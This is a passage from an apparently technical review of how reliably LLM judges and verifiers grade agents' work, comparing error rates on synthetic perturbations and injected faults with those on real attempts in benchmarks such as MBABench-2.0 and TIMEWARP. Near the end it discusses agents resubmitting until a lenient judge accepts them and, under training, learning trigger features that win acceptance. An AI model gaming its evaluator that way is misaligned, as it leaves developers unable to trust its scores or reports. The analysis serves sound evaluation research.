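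P(at most *k* wrong flags) = sum over *j* from 0 to *k* of C(*N*, *j*) × *r*^*j* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − *j*)

Here C(*N*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* criteria out of *N*. The top level has 11 criteria and allows one violation, so the probability is

0.9818¹¹ + 11 × 0.0182 × 0.9818¹⁰ ≈ 0.817 + 0.167 = 0.984

| Importance | Criteria graded by the judge | Violations allowed | Probability of staying within the limit |
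|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra important | 11 | 1 | 98.4% |
| Highly important | 35 | 2 | 97.4% |
| Important | 46 | 3 | 99.0% |
| Not absolutely crucial | 17 | 2 | 99.7% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.946, the figure that Poeltl and colleagues report. This is slightly too low for most tasks because it includes all 109 criteria, some of which don't apply to every task. The 1.82% rate is a larger source of uncertainty because it is based on 17 mistakes. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%, and over that range the chance of passing falls from 99% to 83%.

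The calculation also assumes that wrong flags within a workbook are independent. This is doubtful, because the judge grades all the criteria in one conversation. If it misidentifies a sheet's purpose, it may wrongly fail the criteria on structure, labels and formulas together.

The researchers regraded 90 attempts three times each, and the results bear on this. The judge gave the same verdict in all three runs for 90.0% of the criteria. If every run were independently correct 96.4% of the time, the three verdicts would agree when all were right or all were wrong:

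0.964³ + 0.036³ ≈ 0.90

Poeltl and colleagues give the expected figure as 89.7%, so the match is close. This suggests that most of the judge's mistakes are random and would not recur in another run, as with the constructed examples. But accuracy was measured on 12 attempts and agreement on a different 90, so some repeated mistakes could easily go unnoticed.

This is evidence of independence between runs, but the pass rule requires independence between criteria within a run. Suppose the judge misreads a sheet in one run and gets ten criteria wrong, then makes no mistakes in the other two. Ten criteria have inconsistent verdicts, and the agreement rate is the same as if ten unrelated errors, one per criterion, had been spread over the three runs.

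The scores provide a better test of whether verdicts change independently from run to run. An attempt's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, out of 100. Many independent changes cancel out in the total, so it moves less than it would if the verdicts changed together. For a criterion that the judge flags with probability *q*, three runs agree with probability 1 − 3*q*(1 − *q*), so an agreement of 90.0% means that *q*(1 − *q*) averages 0.033. With independent verdicts and the same rate for every criterion, the variance of the score would be 0.033 times the sum of the squared weights. For the published weights, that sum is roughly 144 if all the criteria apply, leaving out final accuracy, which a program checks. The variance would then be 4.8 and the standard deviation about 2.2 points.

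The researchers measured a standard deviation of 3.0 points, which corresponds to a variance of 9, nearly twice as much. This could be because mistakes occur together, or because the judge changes its verdicts more often on the criteria with the largest weights, such as whether the workbook includes everything the task asked for. The scores don't show which explanation is correct, but they are a reason not to assume independence.

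If wrong flags cluster, a perfect workbook is less likely to pass. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of criteria in half of its gradings and 3.14% in the other half. The average is still 1.82%, but the chance of passing drops from 94.6% to about 90%. That would still be acceptable for a benchmark on which the best agent passes 16% of the tasks.

Two runs disagreed in only 1.5% of comparisons about whether an attempt passed. The rate is low partly because most attempts are nowhere near the limit and a program decides whether the final answers are right. For a perfect workbook, the researchers' figure implies that two runs would disagree about 10% of the time (2 × 0.946 × 0.054).

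Over-acceptance has the opposite effect and can make the rule more lenient in practice. On a task that required a daily forecast over ten years, Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork answered all 130 questions correctly, but its workbook failed because the judge found two violations at the top level, where the rule allows one. The workbook had fixed dates and broke when key inputs changed substantially. If the judge misses each such violation 11.1% of the time, it will overlook at least one of the two in 1 − 0.889² of gradings, or about 21%, and the workbook would then stay within the limit at that level. Poeltl and colleagues therefore describe the pass rate as an upper bound on the share of acceptable workbooks.

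### Sensitivity to the order of a list

Real attempts revealed more mistakes than constructed cases did with the workbooks, but *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports the opposite for a much simpler grading task. The benchmark tests web agents on three sites, each rebuilt in six designs from different periods of the web's history. The agent ends each task by sending the user a short answer. A judge, GPT-5.1, compares this answer with a reference and labels it correct, partially correct or incorrect. Only answers labelled correct earn the reward.

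The judge was tested on 18 answers written to resemble right and wrong responses from a model. Some varied in ways that should not matter, such as "2" for "Two" or a few words before a confirmation code. Others contained errors, such as a code with one character changed. A person checked all 18 verdicts and agreed with 17.

The exception was a task to order three products and share the confirmation codes. The judge rejected an answer that contained all three codes in a different order from the reference, though it accepted the reordered list "Water, Nitrogen, Carbon" on a question about three natural cycles mentioned in a biology article. Ishmam and Marino consider the rejection a minor, borderline case, which is fair because someone who orders three products may expect the codes in the same order. Otherwise it isn't clear which code belongs to which product.

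They then checked 200 randomly chosen agent runs and found that the judge agreed with a human on 197 of them (98.5%). This sample is poorly suited to finding a problem with list order. Only 29 of the benchmark's 231 goals involve a list, so about 25 of the 200 runs would involve one, and order matters in some of those. Even a judge that rejected every harmless reordering might do so only once or twice in 200 runs. However, the sample does indicate that the weakness has little effect on agents' scores, which the 18 handpicked answers could not show.

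The benchmark now relies mainly on verifiers, which cover 229 of the 231 goals and specify whether order matters. Ishmam and Marino tested these in both ways too. Each verifier had to accept the reference answer and three correct answers in other wordings, and reject three near misses and the reference answers to other tasks. A separate model also looked for answers that the verifier would misjudge. The tests exposed five mistakes in the reference answers.

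The verifiers and the judge agreed on 99.87% of real runs, disagreeing on one of 768. But these runs came from a strong agent following plans that people had refined, and the judge passed 757 of them, so an evaluator that accepted everything would have agreed with the judge on 98.6%. The comparison is good evidence that the verifiers rarely reject correct answers. The constructed near misses are a much better test of whether they accept wrong ones, because only 11 of the real runs failed.

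## Whether results on synthetic cases carry over to real work

Synthetic tests made the workbook judge look better than it was on real attempts, while in *TIMEWARP* they exposed a weakness that barely affected real scores. An evaluator that passes a perturbation suite may therefore still be unreliable in use. To infer that it is reliable, a tester has to assume four things:

1. The edits cover the ways in which real attempts differ.
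2. The labels are right.
3. The evaluator's error rates on edited cases match its error rates on attempts.
4. The attempts stay similar over time.

Researchers in software testing and computer vision have long relied on similar assumptions and have checked some of them on a much larger scale than the judge studies described so far.

### Faults that no edit produces

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs and generated 230,000 mutants from the fixed versions. For each bug, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposes the bug. If that test detected a mutant the others had missed, they counted the bug as coupled to that mutant. A developer trying to detect every mutant would then have had a reason to write a similar test.

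They found such a mutant for 73% of the bugs. For the other 95, they worked out what kind of edit would have been needed:

| Edit needed | Bugs | Example of a bug |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger version of a common edit | 25 | Two inputs of the same type in the wrong order |
| A new kind of edit | 7 | A missing call to a function that escapes special characters |
| No obvious edit would do | 63 | A wrong algorithm |

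Wrong algorithms account for 37 of the 63 bugs that no obvious edit would produce. One program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them and testing whether the product was zero. This fails when the product of two non-zero numbers doesn't fit the computer's number format and comes out as zero.

Agents' mistakes are often of this deeper kind. Poeltl and colleagues looked into every MBABench-2.0 attempt with wrong final answers. They attributed 44% of the failures to misread instructions, such as paying the full monthly salary twice a month, and 28% to a lack of professional judgement. Only 11% were errors in implementing a model that the agent had understood. An error injected into a reference solution usually resembles this last group, because the rest of the workbook still follows a correct reading of the task. A workbook built on a misreading can be wrong throughout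 and still be consistent, which leaves a judge with no contradiction to notice. (In MBABench-2.0 a program checks the final answers, but many tasks have no such answer key.)

The best reply is that testers can copy faults from real attempts. For example, they could rebuild the payroll sheet with the salary paid twice and adjust everything that depends on it. They can also write correct solutions that use another method, as some testers of agent-written verifiers did. Both methods make a suite much more realistic, but they only cover differences that somebody has already seen or thought of.

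### How a few wrong labels distort the result

In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 language models to review circuit designs written in Verilog, a language for describing digital hardware. Each of the 120 designs had a correct version and a buggy one. The models received a specification and one version of the circuit, and had to decide, without running a simulation, whether the circuit was correct. Most of the bugs were real mistakes that language models had made when trying to write the circuits, and every buggy version had failed in simulation.

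In six pairs, though, the "buggy" version did the same thing as the correct one and failed only because of quirks in the simulation, such as an explicit delay. These six pairs accounted for half of the bugs the reviewers seemed to miss.

A short calculation shows why 5% of the pairs could have such a large effect. Let *e* be the share of supposedly wrong cases that are really correct. If the evaluator's true over-acceptance rate is *β* and its over-rejection rate is *α*, then

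apparent over-acceptance = (1 − *e*) × *β* + *e* × (1 − *α*)

On the 114 sound pairs, the reviewers together missed 4.3% of the bugs and rejected 23.8% of the correct versions. With *e* at 5%, the apparent over-acceptance rate is 7.9%, and bad labels account for almost half of it, as Mahmud found. The distortion is worse for better evaluators. An evaluator with true error rates of 1% in both directions would appear to miss 5.9% of the errors.

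Testers can check their labels by reviewing the cases where the evaluator disagrees, as Selvam and Ghosh did. But this misses cases where the label and the evaluator's verdict are wrong in the same way. Mahmud avoided the problem by inspecting bugs that had changed few of the simulated outputs, regardless of what the reviewers had said about them. Testers who have no such clue about which labels might be wrong can review a random sample of the cases where the evaluator and the label agree.

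This applies to real attempts too, since most of the bugs in Mahmud's collection were real. Labels for injected errors are often easier to check because the tester knows exactly what changed.

### Error rates on the same designs

Mahmud also tested directly whether reviewers miss real and injected bugs equally often. For 42 of the designs, the collection has both a real bug and a mutant with a single changed operator, which share a specification and a correct version. The 12 reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier because the change is one visible symbol, while a language model's own bug is part of code written to look right.

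The three-to-one ratio is uncertain because the 504 verdicts on each kind come from only 42 designs. One weak reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, also made about half of all the misses in the full collection. But 10 of the 12 models missed more real bugs than mutants, and the workbook judge in MBABench-2.0 missed real violations about three times as often as constructed ones.

Andrews (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, while faults inserted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. The gap in difficulty between synthetic and real faults depends on how hard the tester tries to hide the error, so three is not a general conversion factor.

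The reviewers' over-rejection rate was nearly the same on the two sets (22% and 21%), as expected, because both contained the same correct versions. This similarity doesn't show that an over-rejection rate measured on reference solutions carries over to valid alternatives, which neither set contained.

Testers can correct for part of the mismatch by measuring the miss rate for each kind of error and weighting it by how often agents make that error:

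expected miss rate = sum over kinds of error of (share of real errors × miss rate on injected errors)

This removes the effect of how often the tester injected each kind of error. It doesn't help if real errors are harder to spot than injected errors of the same kind, and the circuit results suggest they often are.

### Whether a suite at least ranks evaluators correctly

A suite with the wrong error rates could still be useful if evaluators that do better on it also do better on real work. Software researchers have argued for years about whether test suites that catch more artificial bugs also catch more real ones.

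Just and colleagues generated 35,141 test suites automatically. Suites that detected more mutants were also more likely to detect the real bug, and the correlation was usually moderate or strong. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that larger suites detect more mutants and more real bugs. When they compared suites of equal size, correlations that had typically ranged from 0.35 to 0.75 fell to between 0.05 and 0.20. Only about 1% of the mutants behaved much like the real bug.

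Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, replied that these low correlations are partly an artefact. A suite either finds a bug or doesn't, while the share of mutants it detects can take many values, so the correlation between the two can't reach 1. If that share is normally distributed and a proportion *p* of the suites find the bug, the highest possible correlation is

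*r*max = exp(−*z*²/2) / √(2π*p*(1 − *p*))

where *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *p*. The maximum is 0.80 when half of the suites find the bug, 0.58 when 90% do and 0.27 when 99% do. In large samples of tests, nearly every suite finds the easy bugs, so even a perfect relationship would look weak. They also argue that holding size fixed makes little sense, because developers don't aim for a number of tests. Trying to detect more mutants is one of the things that makes a suite larger.

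*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) still describes the share of mutants detected as a contested proxy. But both sides of the dispute agree that detecting more mutants makes a test suite better, which matters more in practice. Papadakis and colleagues found that the suites with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more real bugs than random suites of the same size. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), an analysis of almost 15 million mutants, reports that developers who used them wrote more and better tests, and that past high-priority bugs were coupled to mutants. The evidence for using injected faults to find and repair weaknesses is therefore stronger than the evidence for using the mutation score as a forecast.

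Judges are only partly analogous to software tests. A test that detects a mutant must have run the changed code and checked something that depends on it, so it has a good chance of detecting other faults in the same place. A judge has no such mechanism, so detecting a reversed sign doesn't make it any more likely to detect a misread instruction.

Mutation testing also starts from tests that the correct program passes, so it provides no evidence about over-rejection, which matters a great deal for judges. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the bugs in Mahmud's collection, but it rejected 58.8% of the correct circuits. A judge that rejects most things will catch most injected errors and most real ones, so differences in strictness would be enough to make the two catch rates correlate across judges. Strictness plays the role that test-suite size plays in mutation testing, and a fair comparison must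 account for over-rejection.

### Synthetic and natural changes to images

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included added noise, blur and simulated fog. The natural ones used unmodified pictures that differed from the standard test set, such as photographs from a new collection or neighbouring frames of a video.

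A classifier that is better on ordinary pictures will usually be better on unusual ones as well. To separate this from robustness, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts a model's accuracy under the new condition from its ordinary accuracy. They call the remainder effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy under the new condition − accuracy predicted from ordinary accuracy

Suppose models that get 90% of ordinary pictures right usually get 78% of the new ones right. A model that scores 90% on the ordinary pictures and 76% on the new ones then has an effective robustness of −2 points, even if many weaker models score below 76% on the new ones.

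Models' ordinary accuracy almost perfectly predicted their results on new photographs of the same kinds of object, and their robustness to synthetic changes added little or nothing to the prediction. Models trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to pixels were an exception. They did better than predicted on neighbouring video frames, but on average they were less accurate overall than comparable models without that training.

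Other studies found synthetic changes more informative. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) reports that every method that helped with synthetic corruptions also helped with real blurry photographs. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied models that label each part of a street scene and found that average performance on synthetic corruptions correlated strongly with average performance in real bad weather and lighting.

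These results are more compatible with Taori and colleagues' findings than they seem. Real blur closely resembles synthetic blur, while a new collection of photographs differs in ways nobody has specified. A correlation in average performance can also arise because good models do well on everything, an effect Taori and colleagues subtracted.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) found that average performance across all the synthetic corruptions correlated very strongly with performance on real bad-weather and night-time images. Synthetic fog and brightness correlated only weakly when taken alone, even though they imitate those conditions. If judges behave similarly, a suite with many kinds of edit would predict results on real work better than the single edit that looks most like the expected problem.

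The image evidence is only about invariance, since noise and fog leave the right label unchanged. Even for invariance, the analogy fits some edits much better than others. A valid alternative solution differs from the reference in its whole structure, much as a new photograph differs from an old one, so a judge that ignores renamed variables may still reject an unfamiliar algorithm. Adding the comment "correct code" is a synthetic change nearly identical to the natural one, because the text is the same whether a tester or an agent wrote it.

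The method used on synthetic cases carries over to real work better than the findings do. A study that aims to show that a suite predicts how judges will do on real work should check that the suite predicts more than the judges' ordinary accuracy does. This would take results from dozens of judges on both synthetic and real cases.

### Why a clean record on attempts proves little about rare faults

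It might seem safer to test only on real attempts, but a sample of attempts is weak evidence about faults that it seldom contains. Suppose an evaluator misses a certain fault with probability *p*. The chance that it catches all of *n* independent examples is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that is still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

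Gemini 3.8 Flash caught all 114 bugs in Mahmud's main collection, so its true miss rate on bugs like these could be up to about 2.6%. This is the 95% upper confidence bound, approximated as 3/114 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Here *n* is the number of examples of the fault, which can be far smaller than the number of attempts. If one attempt in 50 contains the fault, a sample of 24 attempts has a 62% chance of containing no examples. To show that the evaluator misses the fault less than 5% of the time, a tester would need 60 examples with no misses, which means labelling about 3,000 attempts. The tester could instead inject the fault into 60 different solutions in a few days.

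The examples also have to be independent, and verdicts on several criteria of one attempt are not, because a single misunderstanding by the agent or the judge can affect many of them. If each attempt has *m* verdicts and the errors within an attempt have a correlation of *ρ*, a standard approximation for the number of independent verdicts is

effective number = total verdicts / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

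The expert comparison for MBABench-2.0 had 1,152 verdicts on 12 attempts, or 96 per attempt. Suppose a judge had made no mistakes on them:

| Correlation within an attempt | Effective number of verdicts | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,152 | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.10 | 110 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% |

Even a small correlation removes most of the apparent precision. Nobody has measured the correlation for this judge, so testers should calculate uncertainty by resampling whole attempts, not single verdicts.

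Grading the same case again doesn't add an independent example. Mahmud had three models judge every circuit five times with some randomness. All five verdicts were the same on 93% to 94% of the circuits, and a majority vote didn't improve accuracy. More runs can average out random variation, but these models mostly repeated their mistakes.

### How the choice of error rates changes the answer

Error rates also matter because developers can use them to correct an evaluator's results. Let *t* be the true share of workbooks that violate a criterion, *α* the over-rejection rate and *β* the over-acceptance rate. The evaluator flags two groups of workbooks as violations: those that violate the criterion and that it catches, and those that meet the criterion but that it wrongly fails. The flagged share is therefore

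flagged rate = *t* × (1 − *β*) + (1 − *t*) × *α* = *α* + *t* × (1 − *α* − *β*)

Solving for *t* gives

true rate = (flagged rate − over-rejection) / (1 − over-acceptance − over-rejection)

The denominator is Youden's J. When J is zero, the formula cannot estimate the true rate, because the flagged rate is the same whatever the true rate is.

MBABench-2.0 has two sets of error rates for the same judge, one from constructed examples (0.31% over-rejection and 3.4% over-acceptance) and one from attempts (1.82% and 11.1%). They give these estimates of the true rate:

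| Flagged rate | Using rates from constructed examples | Using rates from attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 9.4% |
| 20% | 20.4% | 20.9% |
| 40% | 41.2% | 43.8% |

For common violations, it makes little difference whether the estimate comes from constructed examples or real attempts. But for a criterion that the judge flags in 2% of workbooks, the two estimates differ by a factor of more than eight. The estimate from constructed examples implies that most of these flags are genuine, while the one from real attempts implies that the judge would flag almost as many workbooks if they all met the criterion.

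The correction is for attempts, so it should use the rates measured on attempts, but those rates are not precise enough to give a reliable figure here. At the lower end of the over-rejection rate's 95% interval (1.1%), the estimated true rate is 1.0%. At the upper end (2.9%), the formula gives a negative number, which means that over-rejection alone could explain all the flags. The rates are also averages over more than 100 criteria, and the judge may never wrongly flag this one. A developer who needs to know how common a rare violation is should have an expert read the flagged workbooks, which avoids the formula and takes little time if there are only a few. The expert should also read a sample of the unflagged workbooks to find violations that the judge missed.

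### What happens when verdicts select the solutions

Even an accurate measurement of a judge's error rate can go out of date, because better agents make different mistakes. In MBABench-2.0, Poeltl and colleagues attribute 85% of the strongest agents' wrong answers to misreading or poor judgement and 13% to errors in building or delivering the workbook. For the weaker agents, the figures are 52% and 47%. Suppose a judge misses 20% of the errors from misreading or poor judgement and 5% of those in building or delivering the workbook. It would miss about 13% of the weaker agents' wrong answers and 18% of the strongest agents'.

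Small changes to the evaluator can also matter. Mahmud's reviewers originally gave a verdict and then a reason. When a new prompt required them to trace the circuit and write the reason before the verdict, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct circuits. Error rates measured with the old prompt would be badly wrong for the new one.

An error rate that seems tolerable for a single verdict can be too high when the evaluator's verdicts decide which solutions are kept, because an agent can keep submitting attempts until one passes. Suppose an agent can't meet a criterion, and the evaluator wrongly accepts each of its attempts with probability *β*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts is accepted is 1 − (1 − *β*)^*n*. With 20 attempts, this is 50% at MBABench-2.0's over-acceptance rate on constructed examples and 90%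 at its rate on real attempts.

Training has a stronger effect than repeated sampling because the agent learns which features lead to acceptance, such as the trigger words in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. An error rate measured before training is therefore weak evidence of how often the evaluator will misjudge the trained agent's attempts.

The same problem arises for agents that write programs for robots. These agents often revise a program until it passes in a simulator. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers rarely measure whether such a pass carries over to the physical robot, and calls for checks that are "reliable enough to trust under search".

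One response is to update the evaluator along with the agent. Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026) point out in *DUET* that the best judge for an agent is the one that makes the smallest errors on the agent's current work, so the best judge changes whenever the agent does. Their system revises the judge's instructions and the agent's in alternate rounds, without changing the underlying models. On four benchmarks, both the agent and the judge improved, and the agents did better than with a fixed judge.

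Having an agent and a judge learn from each other is a promising way to keep the judge useful, but the judge still needs testing. The updates use no reference answers or quality labels, and by default a separate labelled set is used only to choose the best version and decide when to stop. The agent and judge could therefore come to share a mistake. Each revision also creates a new evaluator, so somebody has to measure its error rates again, using labels that neither the agent nor the judge produced.

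### A design that uses both kinds of case

A workable test plan uses each kind of case for the questions it can answer:

| Question | Cases to use | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Does irrelevant form affect the verdict? | Correctness-preserving edits, plus identical repeats | Excess flip rate in each direction |
| Does the evaluator catch a particular fault, even a rare one? | The fault injected into many different solutions | Miss rate for each kind of fault, next to over-rejection of the clean copies |
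| Does it accept other correct methods? | Attempts and expert solutions that differ from the reference | Over-rejection of valid alternatives |
| How far can its scores be trusted for these agents? | A random sample of their attempts with expert labels | Both error rates, with uncertainty calculated over whole attempts |
| Does it still work after training or search? | A new sample of the selected attempts | Share of accepted work that is wrong |

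The perturbation suite should come first because it is cheap to run. If a judge changes its verdict because of a comment, or misses obvious injected errors, developers should fix it before paying experts to label attempts. They can also rerun the suite whenever they change the judge's model or prompt.

The next step is to label a random sample of attempts from the agents that the evaluator will grade. If the budget allows, the tester can add cases on which two evaluators disagree, weighted as in the MiniWeb audit.

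The two sets should then share tasks, as in Mahmud's comparison. For each task, the tester takes the reference and a correct attempt that uses another method, and injects the same fault into a copy of each. If the judge passes the clean reference but fails the clean attempt, it is probably relying on resemblance to the reference. If it catches the fault in the reference but misses it in the attempt, it may have found the fault only by comparing the faulty copy with the reference. If it catches the injected fault in both but misses similar faults made by agents, the injected faults are too easy, and the tester should replace them with copies of the ones the judge missed.

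This comparison needs about 175 independent faults of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 3.4% versus 11.1%. That is realistic for a whole benchmark but not for each of 109 criteria, so the tester should group similar criteria or concentrate on the most important ones.

Once the evaluator starts selecting solutions, experts should regularly label a fresh random sample of the attempts it accepts and a smaller sample of those it rejects. A sudden rise in the pass rate is a good reason to do this ahead of schedule. If the experts find a new kind of wrong solution among the accepted attempts, developers should stop using the verdicts as rewards until they have repaired the evaluator. They should then add that fault to the suite so that later versions have to catch it.
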